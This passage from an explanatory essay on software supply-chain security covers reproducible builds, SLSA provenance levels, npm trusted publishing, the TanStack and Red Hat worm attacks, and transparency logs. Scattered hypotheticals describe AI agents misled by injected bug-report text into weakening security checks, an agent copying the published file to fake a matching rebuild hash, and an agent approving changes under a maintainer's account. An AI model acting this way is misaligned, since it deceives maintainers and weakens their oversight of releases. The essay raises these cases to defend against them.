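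The registries that most developers install from are far behind distributions like Debian on reproducible builds. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main registry for Python. The share of byte-for-byte matches was 15.4% for one automatic rebuilding tool and 19.1% for another, according to the abstract, which appears in the July report of Reproducible Builds (2026). Debian controls its own build machines and records what they do, while PyPI accepts finished files from thousands of publishers. As Cannon notes, PyPI also has no defined way to perform a reproducible build.

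Dietrich and colleagues also wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds whose source files were equivalent, it accepted 60.2% for one tool and 78.9% for the other. OSS Rebuild, a Google project announced in Suozzo's *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (2025), similarly removes details such as an archive's compression before comparing. Ignoring such differences makes rebuilding useful for many more packages, but users then have to trust that the comparison program ignores only harmless ones, which isn't necessary when comparing two hashes.

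Builds can also stop working with age. In another study in the July Reproducible Builds report, Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that the F-Droid store had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, or about 78% overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. Anyone who wants to check a release independently should therefore do so soon after publication.

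### Honest source and honest instructions

Comparing hashes protects people who download the software only if the source and build instructions are trustworthy, the rebuilders are independent, and someone acts when the hashes differ. Agents can undermine each of these conditions.

Suppose the date library's agent writes something malicious into the leap-year fix, because a bug report steered it or it copied a bad example, and Tomas merges the change. Every rebuilder builds from the same malicious source, so every hash matches. The hashes also match if a second agent reviewed and approved the change. Levsen concedes in the slides that insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure.

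Reproducibility does narrow the search in such a case, because the malicious code has to be in the source, where outsiders can find it and the project's history shows who added it. But they need to know which commit the release came from, and auditors usually rely on its tag. Yan Li and colleagues tested this on 2,984 PyPI packages for a paper in the same July report. Looking up tags seemed to work for 85% of them. For the remaining 15%, an auditor would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits in total. Their method, which matches the contents of files, reduced that to under 65,000. OSS Rebuild does not approve a package with code that isn't in the public repository. A similar check on the xz archive could have flagged the build script.

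Build instructions are easier to overlook than source. The survey of vibe coding found that agents modify build configurations with little oversight, and a new line in a build file may look like routine maintenance. If the line fetches a malicious component from a fixed address, every rebuilder fetches it too. In *Attestable Build Chain*, one of the papers in the Reproducible Builds report for June, Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki argue that a rebuild can't confirm that a build used the intended tools and inputs, and may reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose recording which files a build reads while it runs, so that an outsider can check the list.

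An agent can also make a build impossible to reproduce. Suppose Ines adds a step that asks a language model to translate the library's error messages during the build. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two builds would contain different translations and have different hashes. Turning the randomness off isn't always enough. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random choice disabled and got 80 different answers. Rounding in the calculations depended on how many other requests the server was handling. After the team rewrote the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a rebuilder who calls a commercial model over the internet can't change those routines. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time anyone repeats the build.

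Ines can avoid the problem by running the model before the build and saving its translations in the repository. The translations are then ordinary source that Tomas can read and every rebuilder can copy. The same applies to code that an agent generates. The model's randomness doesn't affect reproducibility when the build only includes a saved file of its output.

### Independent rebuilders

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance each month of making a particular rebuilder confirm a malicious file. If the three rebuilders are independent, the chance that at least two of them confirm it is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If the 1% is instead the chance that the attacker has corrupted a component all three rely on, they fail together and the risk is 1%, more than thirty times as high. Adding a fourth rebuilder with the same component would not lower that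 risk, so the number of rebuilders is a poor measure of safety.

Rebuilders' independence is already limited. Levsen counted five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, all running rebuilderd, and asked for more volunteers. Rebuilders may also download dependencies from the same registry and use the same compiler, so a compromise in either could produce matching malicious builds, the problem Thompson described for compilers. But they generally don't share the publisher's pipeline, which would have helped in the TanStack attack. The malicious code there entered through a cache on GitHub, and a clean rebuild would not have matched the published package, according to SLSA.

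Agents could add a new component that rebuilders share. Projects often describe their build steps in documentation for human readers. Older automatic tools struggle with prose, so Suozzo expected language models to be useful for rebuilding. But the publisher writes that documentation. If three rebuilders used the same model to read it, a misleading passage or a flaw in the model could affect all of them in the same way. An agent whose goal is a matching hash might also take a shortcut, such as copying a ready-made file from the publisher's release into the rebuild. The hashes would then match even though nobody had tested the source.

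As a remedy, Wheeler's test suggests using rebuilders that fail in different ways, even if none of them is perfect. One could use an agent, another a recipe written by a person, and a third a different compiler with its own copy of the dependencies. A different compiler would usually produce a different file, so the third rebuilder would first have to use its compiler to rebuild the normal one, as in Wheeler's steps 2 and 3. That is a lot of work for a date library, but it may be worthwhile for the compilers and login programs that everything else depends on.

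### Acting on a mismatch

Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced on 10 May that packages can no longer move into the next release if they are new and rebuilders can't reproduce them, or if they used to be reproducible and no longer are. Gevers added that maintainers can ask for an exception if they explain why they can't fix the problem. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

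This works because mismatches are uncommon in Debian. On PyPI, where roughly four in five rebuilds differ from the published file, a mismatch is very weak evidence of an attack. Nobody would block a release over one, and a malicious difference could easily go unnoticed among thousands of stray timestamps. Packages therefore have to be reproducible before anyone can treat a mismatch as a sign of attack.

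Requiring packages to be reproduced can also delay urgent updates. Levsen's figures show that only 82.7% of trixie's security updates on PCs were reproducible. The set of packages was small, and the failures came from just 15 sources, but these are the updates that users most need to install at once. A machine that accepted only reproduced packages would have refused some of them, and its owner, or an agent that manages it, would then have a good reason to turn the rule off.

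An agent could take over the tedious job of sorting mismatches by reading diffoscope's output, setting aside timestamp differences and passing the rest to a person. This would be worth having on PyPI, provided that the agent can't approve a file by itself. An attacker may have written some of the text the agent reads, and mislabelling one difference as harmless would hide the evidence from the rebuild.

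### Agents that repair old builds

Agents may do more good than harm to reproducible builds, because much of the work is fixing repetitive faults. The best recent evidence is *RELAY* (Nourry and Higo, 2026), which found that 69.7% of 14,159 old builds from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs for crashes, could no longer be rebuilt and verified. Packages and old tools were no longer available, and download addresses had changed. Many of the failures had the same few symptoms, so a repair for one build could often fix others.

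The Relay system gives a language model the error logs of a few typical failures and asks for a general repair rule. It then tests the rule by rebuilding. If the build succeeds or gets past the original error, Relay stores the rule and applies it to other cases without calling the model again. One rule, which installs whichever version of the Rust compiler is missing, helped recover 22 builds across seven projects. Relay rejects any attempt to alter the program's source.

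The rules contributed to 469 restored builds, 238 from a fully automatic campaign that took two weeks and 231 from three months of work with human guidance. This comparison may favor the automatic campaign, which started with a working system and could have benefited from what the researchers had learned. Agents that worked on each build separately restored about as many as the rules did, but needed 2.3 to 3.6 times as many build runs for each success. The two methods succeeded on different cases, and together they restored 37 to 39 builds in a sample of 50. On 57 further cases that the rules had not fixed, agents restored between 17.5% and 28.1%.

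A restored build may still not be reproducible. Nourry and Higo checked that the old program was built and still crashed on the recorded input, which was enough for their security research, but they didn't compare it bit for bit with a published file. *EvidenT* (2026), which describes a similar repair system, warns that aggressive changes often undermine reproducibility, so the system is designed to favor small repairs. An agent that replaces a missing compiler with a newer one may get a build running again but rule out a matching hash.

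There is less evidence about exact matches. Suozzo reported that Google's early experiments with language models showed the approach was viable even for the most complex builds, with limited human help, but gave no success rate. OSS Rebuild already worked at some scale without depending on agents. Around its launch, Willison used an AI coding tool to count its published results and found 5,028 packages from PyPI, 2,437 from the Rust registry and 2,048 from npm.

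Rebuilding also suits agents because others can easily check the result. If an agent writes a recipe that turns the public source into exactly the published file, it matters little how the agent arrived at the recipe or whether it understood the program. Rebuilders can run the recipe without the agent, as Relay does with its rules, and compare the hashes. Someone has to read the recipe first to make sure it starts from the public source and doesn't copy in the finished file or fetch anything unexplained. For the date library, that would mean reading a few lines.

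## Provenance records and short-lived pipeline identities

Repeating a build takes time, and on a registry such as PyPI it usually gives a different file. A provenance attestation is much faster to check. It is a signed statement, made during the build, that identifies the artifact's builder and source. For an artifact *A*, it contains roughly *P* = (H(*A*), repository, commit, workflow, builder), plus a signature on *P*. Anyone can compare H(*A*) with the hash of the downloaded file and then look up where the file was built.

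The attestation is useful only if outsiders can't get one signed in the project's name. On npm, preventing that depends on the same short-lived identity that now lets pipelines upload packages without a stored token.

### Why projects moved away from stored tokens

In September 2025 the first Shai-Hulud worm hit dozens of maintainer accounts and published more than 500 malicious versions across 195 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. GitHub explained in a later summary of the attacks that such malware collects credentials from the machines it reaches and uses them to publish more copies. A publishing token that never expires is useful to attackers because it still works whenever they use it.

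GitHub decided to retire the oldest type of npm token and shorten the life of the others. Its *Strengthening npm security* (2025) acknowledges that frequent rotation is hard for automated workflows, because somebody has to put each new token into the pipeline, and recommends trusted publishing instead.

npm had offered this since July 2025. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Less than ten months later, the TanStack attackers extracted one and published with it.

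Even after maintainers set up trusted publishing for a package, npm continues to accept tokens for it until they disallow them in its settings. npm also requires a package to exist before anyone can configure trusted publishing, so someone has to upload the first version another way. In August 2026, InfoQ (2026) described trusted publishing as still optional and unevenly adopted.

### From identity token to upload

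Sigstore is an open-source project that runs a free signing service. It lets a pipeline sign without a permanent key. When Tomas tags version 2.4.1 of the date library, the release goes through these steps:

1. **Identity.** The run asks GitHub for a workflow identity token. GitHub signs a short list of facts about the run, including the repository, the workflow file and the commit. The run can do this only if the workflow file gives it permission.
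2. **Certificate.** The runner creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore with the identity token. Sigstore checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that ties the key to this workflow in this repository. The certificate lasts ten minutes.
3. **Signature.** The runner computes the hash of the finished package, writes the attestation and signs it with the new secret key. It then discards the key.
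4. **Record.** Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, with the time.
5. **Upload.** The run presents an identity token to npm. npm compares the repository and workflow with those that Ines entered in the package's settings. If they match, it issues an upload credential that expires within minutes, and the run uploads the package and its attestation.

The certificate in step 2 serves the same purpose as the code-signing certificate for a desktop program, but it names a workflow instead of a company and lasts ten minutes instead of up to 460 days. The recorded time lets people check the signature years later, as a timestamp does for an old Windows program. A key stolen an hour after the release is useless because its certificate has expired.

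An intruder on the runner during those minutes can still sign and upload. The project also can't undo a bad signature by revoking the certificate, because it has already expired. The registry has to withdraw the package, but the attestation stays in the log and still passes a signature check.

### The build levels of SLSA

SLSA, the specification whose list of attacks appeared earlier, grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

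| Level | What the build must have | What it protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates runs from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

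npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2. This is enough to expose an impostor who uploads a package under a confusingly similar name, because the impostor can't get GitHub to confirm that the file came from Ines and Tomas's repository. It would also have helped in the Codecov case, where the attacker put a file directly into the download storage. That file would have had no provenance from the expected builder.

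Level 2 is weak against code that runs inside the build. The date library's tests use several packages written by strangers, and all of them run on the same machine as the release. If the release job has permission to request an identity token, any of these packages can also request one, use it to obtain a certificate, and sign an attestation for any file.

At SLSA level 3, the build platform observes the build from outside and records which source and instructions it used. It signs this record somewhere the build steps can't reach, so they can't forge it. According to SLSA, users at level 2 trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at level 3 they trust the platform.

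On GitHub, projects can currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Whoever controls the shared workflow must then be trustworthy, but this is still an improvement if a few specialists maintain it for thousands of projects. Level 3 protects users only if the registry or their install program rejects files that lack it. Otherwise, an attacker who can upload a level 2 file has no need to reach level 3.

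### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack released its JavaScript libraries through trusted publishing, with attestations, and its release workflow had no long-lived token for attackers to steal. According to SLSA's account, three boundaries failed one after another.

One of TanStack's workflows measured the size of the project's libraries whenever somebody opened a pull request. It ran code from the pull request with the main repository's rights, so the attackers could open a pull request from outside the project and have their code run with those rights.

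The second boundary was between workflows. GitHub let this minor workflow and the release workflow share a cache of downloaded packages. The attackers' code altered the cache, and the release workflow later loaded it.

The third was between the build and its identity. Once the attackers' code was running in the release workflow, it took the identity token from the runner's memory and published directly to npm. This bypassed the workflow step that applied the rule about when to publish.

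All 84 malicious versions had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A user who checked the signature and compared every entry with its expected value would have found nothing wrong.

The TanStack packages had valid attestations, but their builds met only level 2, not level 3 as several news reports said. Level 3 requires that a build can't poison another build's cache, access the secrets used to sign provenance, or influence a later build's environment. The TanStack builds met none of these requirements. The mistake is easy to make because a signature check shows who signed a statement but not how well the signer was isolated from the build.

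The SLSA project concludes that a level 3 platform would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in that conclusion because it wrote the levels, but the published requirements support it by explicitly ruling out cache poisoning. They wouldn't have prevented the first failure, since SLSA doesn't assess whether a workflow runs outsiders' code with too many permissions. An attacker who exploits such a workflow may find other things to steal.

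In June 2026, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from altering the cache that other workflows use. It also changed a widely used download step so that, in the riskiest situations, it refuses to download outsiders' code unless the project opts out. These changes address the first two boundaries, but they don't by themselves keep build steps from reaching the signing identity.

#### The failed runs

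The clearest sign of trouble was that GitHub listed both publishing runs as failed even though new versions had appeared on npm.

Standard provenance tools don't check a run's status, and the attestation can't include it because the run signs the attestation before finishing. Somebody would have had to compare the two services' records. An automatic alert for uploads from failed runs would do this. It would produce some false alarms, for example when a run publishes properly and then fails to post the announcement, but TanStack could have tolerated a few.

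It is uncertain how much time the alert would have saved. An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, and the maintainers deprecated the malicious versions within the hour, according to the timeline in Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. Deprecation only shows a warning, so people could still install those versions until npm removed the files later that evening. SLSA suggests that an alert could have cut the exposure by hours, but that would have required npm to remove the files much sooner.

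#### The worm that followed

The security company Socket said the attack and the worm it released were part of a campaign that had begun on 29 April, and it suspected a group called TeamPCP. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reported that the attackers called the campaign "Mini Shai-Hulud" and that it targeted PyPI as well as npm.

Companies that used the libraries became victims too. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems.

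TeamPCP published the worm's code, and somebody soon reused it in a variant called Miasma, which appeared on 1 June in 32 packages from Red Hat, a large Linux company. Within days it had spread to more than 80 packages and at least 286 malicious versions, according to OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages. The variant for the Ruby language appeared to be a language model's translation of the original.

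### What npm compares before it accepts an upload

The Red Hat attackers controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, so they didn't need a cache or a flaw in the release workflow. They probably gained control through credentials stolen from a developer's computer, although BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) says nobody had confirmed this.

Red Hat required a review for changes to its main branch. The attackers instead put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, some of which existed for only a second. npm accepted the uploads because the repository and the workflow's filename matched the package's settings. It didn't check the branch or the contents of the workflow file. PyPI's version of trusted publishing works the same way.

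Projects can close this gap by requiring a GitHub "environment", a set of rules that a job must satisfy before it runs. The rules can limit publishing to a protected branch, and npm can require the environment's name. BoostSecurity inferred from the successful uploads that Red Hat had not required an environment. It also complains more broadly that the safe setting is optional and that most projects never turn it on.

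The attestations recorded the temporary branches accurately, so anyone who had checked the branch name would have seen that the releases were unusual. npm has since deleted the malicious versions, but the evidence remains in Sigstore's log. BoostSecurity quotes the researcher Adnan Khan as saying that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs [personal access tokens] into the new npm token". A stolen GitHub token can have the same effect as a stolen npm token, even though the project no longer has an npm token.

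#### Repository names that others could claim

Another weakness was in how npm identified repositories. GitHub gives each repository an address, such as "ines/dates", and a permanent number. If Ines renames her account, the number stays the same, but the old address may become available to someone else. The identity token contains both the address and the number, but npm checked only the address until a package had its first successful release from that repository.

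Suppose Ines sets up trusted publishing, renames her account before publishing with it and forgets to update npm. The package's settings still point to "ines/dates", so a stranger who registers that address can publish the date library without stealing anything. npm doesn't test the settings when a maintainer saves them, so an unused or outdated entry could easily go unnoticed.

The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 npm packages exposed in this way. Together they had over a million downloads a month (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). That is only several hundred per package on average, and GitHub already retired the names of some busier repositories when their owners changed. But a single exposed package could have started a worm if a developer with wider release rights had installed it.

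Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories. The resulting release had a valid attestation for the repository that had taken over the old address. Bloom researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new trusted publishing configuration expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

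This greatly reduces the risk, since an attacker now has at most two days to claim the address of an unused configuration. The change could have come sooner, because the researcher Tal Skverer had publicly described the reuse of names in GitHub's identity tokens in February 2025, according to BoostSecurity, five months before npm launched trusted publishing.

### Where the file came from, and whether anyone wanted it

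A stricter comparison would have stopped the Red Hat uploads and the takeover of old addresses, but there was no mismatch to find in a smaller attack in September 2026. That attack targeted dforge-mcp, a package for connecting AI models to outside tools. Someone used its maintainer's account for 105 minutes, pushed malicious code to the main branch and changed the release workflow to publish unattended. The malicious version was the latest on npm for about 36 minutes.

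The malicious package's attestation correctly named the repository, the workflow, the main branch and the attacker's commit. Because the malicious code was in the source, a level 3 platform would have built the same file, and a rebuilder starting from that commit should have got it too. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, as saying, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

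A provenance attestation can show which platform built a file, from which repository and commit, and with which workflow. It can't show whether the people responsible for the project wanted that code to run. At level 2, the build details are also open to some doubt, because code inside the build may have influenced them.

In Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), a Node.js maintainer on whom the Axios attackers had tried the same trick argues that provenance is "worse than useless" once attackers control a maintainer's computer, because it makes a malicious package look credible. A valid attestation would mislead users who take it as proof that a package is safe. But investigators could use the dforge-mcp attestation to find the exact commit that introduced the malware, which they couldn't have done after an upload with a stolen npm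 token. Provenance also stops attackers who have an npm password but no access to the repository, provided that somebody rejects files without it.

### What the source track adds

SLSA's build levels say nothing about how a commit got into the repository. Version 1.2 added a separate source track for this, and SLSA's *Source* defines its levels:

- **Level 1** requires a version control system, which the date library already has on GitHub.
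- **Level 2** requires a permanent history of the branch and a signed record, made at the time, of who changed it and which rules were in force.
- **Level 3** requires the system to enforce the project's own rules continuously, for example that every change passes the tests before a merge.
- **Level 4** requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

The record for level 3 must show that the rules applied without a break. If Ines turns off the tests for an afternoon to push through an urgent fix, the project can't claim continuous enforcement across that gap and has to start counting again from a later commit.

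Level 4 would probably have stopped the dforge-mcp attacker, who controlled one account and would have needed another person's approval. It would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious code came from the cache and was never in a reviewed commit. A user who wants protection from both kinds of attack has to require high levels on both tracks.

The review requirement is the hardest to meet because many packages have a single maintainer. In April 2025, SLSA (2025) called it controversial within its own community and said the group had put off the discussion. The final version makes it the highest level, so smaller projects can still reach the other three levels.

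Build provenance has a standard format, but each source control system may choose its own format for the detailed source record. The system then issues a short standard summary that gives the commit's level. The stranger's install program could use the summary to reject any commit below level 3, but it couldn't rely on finding the same details about each change on every platform.

### An agent inside the release workflow

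Suppose Ines puts her AI agent into the release workflow itself. When Tomas pushes a tag, the agent fixes any failing tests and writes the changelog. The workflow then builds and publishes the package.

The agent needs no npm account because it works inside a run that npm already trusts, and its actions carry the project's identity. If a passage in a bug report misleads the agent into weakening a security check, Sigstore still issues the usual certificate and npm still accepts the upload. The attestation contains the same kinds of entries as it would if Tomas had written every line.

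The attestation may also point to the wrong source. It lists the commit that Tomas tagged, but the agent fixed the tests afterwards on the runner, so the published package contains changes that are not in the repository. An auditor who follows the attestation to the commit will read code that differs from what the stranger installed. Somebody could find the difference by rebuilding the library from the commit, if the build is reproducible.

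A level 3 platform would prevent the agent from stealing the signing secret or writing a false attestation, but the agent could still change the package, because the platform carries out the project's instructions and Ines has included the agent in them. SLSA states that isolation doesn't show whether the source or the build configuration was written with good intentions.

Ines can avoid much of this by separating the agent from the release. The agent can work in an earlier workflow that cannot request an identity token, and propose its fixes as a pull request. After Tomas reviews and merges them, a release workflow without an agent builds the result. BoostSecurity similarly recommends letting only the publishing job request a token. The two workflows must not share a cache that the agent can alter, because that would repeat TanStack's second failure.

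npm now enforces part of this separation. With the October changes, it refuses identity tokens from runs that start when somebody comments on an issue, and it already refused them from the type of pull request run that TanStack's attackers exploited. Many agents start work when a person mentions them in a comment, and such a run can no longer publish through trusted publishing. This is a sensible default, since on a public repository that person could be anyone.

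Since September, maintainers can also give a package several trusted publishing configurations, each with its own permissions. Ines could let one workflow publish test versions and limit another to submitting stable versions for a maintainer's approval. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a permission that lets a workflow choose which version carries the label "latest", the version people get if they don't request a particular one. GitHub leaves this permission off by default, and Ines should think carefully before turning it on for a workflow that includes an agent, because moving the label changes what users install even when nobody uploads a new file.

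### Whether the record shows that an agent took part

SLSA's standard build provenance has no field for an AI agent. An auditor can sometimes infer that one was used by opening the workflow file at the recorded commit and finding a step that calls an agent. This doesn't show which model version ran, what text it read or which files it changed. If the agent worked before the release, on Ines's laptop or in another workflow, the release workflow may contain no trace of it.

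SLSA's source track comes closer because it requires a record of who made each change. A "trusted person" must be human, so an agent can't be one of the two reviewers at level 4. A "trusted robot" is automation that the project has authorised for defined tasks and may permanently exempt from review. SLSA gives Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, as an example.

It is unclear whether an AI agent should qualify as a trusted robot. The definition requires that no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. Dependabot follows fixed rules, so protecting its code largely protects its behaviour. But a stranger can change what an agent does by writing a bug report, without touching its code. Ines's agent could therefore meet the definition's wording while still being open to the kind of influence it seems meant to exclude. If she exempted the agent from review, the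 project could still claim level 4.

Some proposals would record the agent explicitly. In Rig Research's *Security*, a design from a small project, an agent signs a plan before it starts work. The plan includes the issue the agent is working on, the model and a hash of its prompt. Later steps add signed records of the commit, the review and the build, and a final check blocks the software if any record is missing. *Security* says that no production system had publicly shown the full chain for AI-written code as of early 2026.

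If a model turned out to insert a particular flaw regularly, Ines could use such a record to list every release the model had worked on, much as Debian can look up packages built with a bad compiler. An investigator trying to show that a bug report had misled the agent would need the text the agent read, not just a hash of the prompt, so somebody would have to keep that text.

The record also depends on agents having their own identities. The agent on Ines's laptop uses her GitHub account, so even a source record that met every SLSA requirement would attribute the agent's commit to Ines. If the agent used her account to approve one of Tomas's changes, the record would show that two people had agreed to it.

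## Transparency logs and the time it takes to notice

Some false certificates and malicious releases pass every automatic check, and only the party they impersonate could recognise them. Ines would know that she hadn't released version 2.4.2 of the date library, but she would first have to learn that it existed. She can look for it in a transparency log, a public list. The log's operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one unnoticed.

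### DigiNotar's secret certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority for websites. A website's certificate ties a public key to an address such as google.com, and in 2011 most browsers accepted a certificate for any address from any authority they trusted. Intruders entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued their first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's report on the case (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

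As at Adobe, the intruders misused keys held in a hardware security module. They controlled the servers that sent requests to it, and some of the keys were active.

The company detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. It kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom (2011), a Dutch digital rights group. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites, which someone used for weeks to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used, so it showed a warning to a user in Iran who was logging in to Gmail. The user asked about the warning on a forum, and the certificate became public on 28 August, seven weeks after the first forgery. Fox-IT counted about 298,000 internet addresses that had been exposed to it, 95% of them in Iran.

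Google could not have looked the certificate up earlier, because no complete public list of certificates existed. DigiNotar kept its own records on servers that the intruders controlled, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. A lack of suspicious entries therefore proved nothing, and nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems.

Certificate Transparency removes this secrecy with public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to one or more logs, and the log returns a signed timestamp (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*). Browsers can then reject certificates that lack a timestamp. Chrome requires logging for certificates from public authorities, according to *A Difference Without a Distinction*, a study of package registries (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). Anyone who wants to use a false Google certificate against Chrome users therefore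 has to submit it to a log that Google can read.

### How a log proves that it is complete

A log may hold a billion entries, so a browser or install program can't download all of them to check one. Instead, the log arranges the entries in a hash tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The log signs the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

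```
                  root
             /            \
         h1-4              h5-8
        /    \            /    \
     h1-2    h3-4      h5-6    h7-8
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4    h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose version 2.4.1 of the date library is entry 3. To prove that the entry is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The stranger's machine then does the following:

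1. It computes h3 from the entry, and combines it with h4 to get h3-4.
2. It combines h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
3. It combines h1-4 with h5-8 and compares the result with the signed root.

An inclusion proof lets a verifier check that an entry is in the log by combining the entry's hash with a short list of other hashes and comparing the result with the log's root hash. If the entry were missing or different, the result would not match. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the list, so a log with 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs thirty. At 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up 960 bytes.

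A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose Ines saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The log gives her h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. She combines h1-4 with h5-6, which should give the root she saved. Then she combines h5-6 with h7-8 and combines h1-4 with the result, which should give the new root. If someone had changed entry 2 in the meantime, h1-4 would be different and no set of hashes would fit both roots.

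Neither proof protects against a log operator who keeps two lists. The operator could show the stranger a list that includes a malicious version 2.4.2 and show Ines a list without it. Each list would have its own root and valid proofs, so neither person would notice a problem. They would discover the fraud only by comparing roots, since two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until there are ways to address this. One remedy is for independent witnesses to check and countersign each root, and for install programs to reject roots without enough countersignatures.

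### Logs for software

Developers who use the programming language Go publish a version by tagging it in their own repository instead of uploading it to a central registry. Anyone who controls the repository could later move the tag to different code. Google runs a transparency log, the Go checksum database, which records the hash of a public version when someone first requests it. Go's install tool checks this log by default when a project adds a new version. If the date library were written in Go, everyone who used the default settings would get the same version 2.4.1 or an error.

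The log protects whichever code came first, even if it was malicious. Malicious code can also be difficult to remove. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) measures an automated attack campaign in the Go ecosystem and examines malicious modules that persist after a takedown.

Sigstore's public log, Rekor, holds an entry for every release that the date library's workflow signs. Ines can run a program that checks the log for new entries from her repository and alerts her to any she didn't expect. TanStack's malicious versions had genuine Sigstore attestations, so a program like this could have alerted the project's maintainers.

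A company can also log its own releases. Google does this for the system software of its Pixel phones, and owners can check that their phone's software matches a public entry. Someone who stole Google's signing key and prepared a version for one victim would have to list it publicly or hope that the victim never checked.

Go's tool normally refuses a version that it can't find in the log, but npm installs packages whether or not Rekor has an entry for them. Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of a random sample. Someone who stole an npm token could upload a version of the date library that never appears in Rekor, so Ines also has to watch npm's list of versions.

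### How long malicious releases stay up

People can keep installing a malicious release after it is logged, until someone reads the entry, recognises the problem and gets the file withdrawn.

The harm from this delay depends on how popular the package is. In October 2026, attackers added malware to LiteLLM, a tool used by AI developers. The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on analysing Python packages with AI agents, mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half years.

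| Malicious software | Time until discovery or withdrawal | Known reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | About 2 hours | About 49,000 downloads |
| Axios, 2026 | About 3 hours | Unknown, but the packages had nearly 100 million downloads a week |
| CCleaner, 2017 | 4 weeks | About 2.27 million users |
| xz, 2024 | 5 weeks | Test versions of Debian and Fedora |
| Credential stealer on PyPI, 2021–2024 | 3 years and 8 months | 37,100 downloads |

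The LiteLLM malware was downloaded more times in two hours than the credential stealer was in its whole time on PyPI. If the LiteLLM downloads came at an even rate of about 400 a minute, there would have been about 8,000 before an alarm at 20 minutes. The number of victims is probably lower than the number of downloads, since mirrors and security scanners also download packages. The attack continued after the file was withdrawn, and within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials.

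In the TanStack attack, the first warning came long before npm removed the files. The attackers published everything between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to TanStack's own *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026). Appwrite reported that Socket says its AI scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes of publication, which would be well before the outside researcher's public warning. InfoQ reported that TanStack acknowledged learning of the compromise from outside researchers, not from its own alerts.

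### Waiting before installing

Users can delay installing new versions so that others have time to find problems first. With a minimum release age, also called a cooldown, the installer ignores versions younger than, for example, seven days and picks the newest one that is old enough. If a registry withdraws a malicious version after *r* hours, a machine with a cooldown of *w* hours can install it only if *w* is less than *r*.

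Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. These are good results for a simple rule, but the sample contains only attacks that someone discovered and documented. A seven-day wait would not have protected anyone from CCleaner's backdoor or the credential stealer on PyPI.

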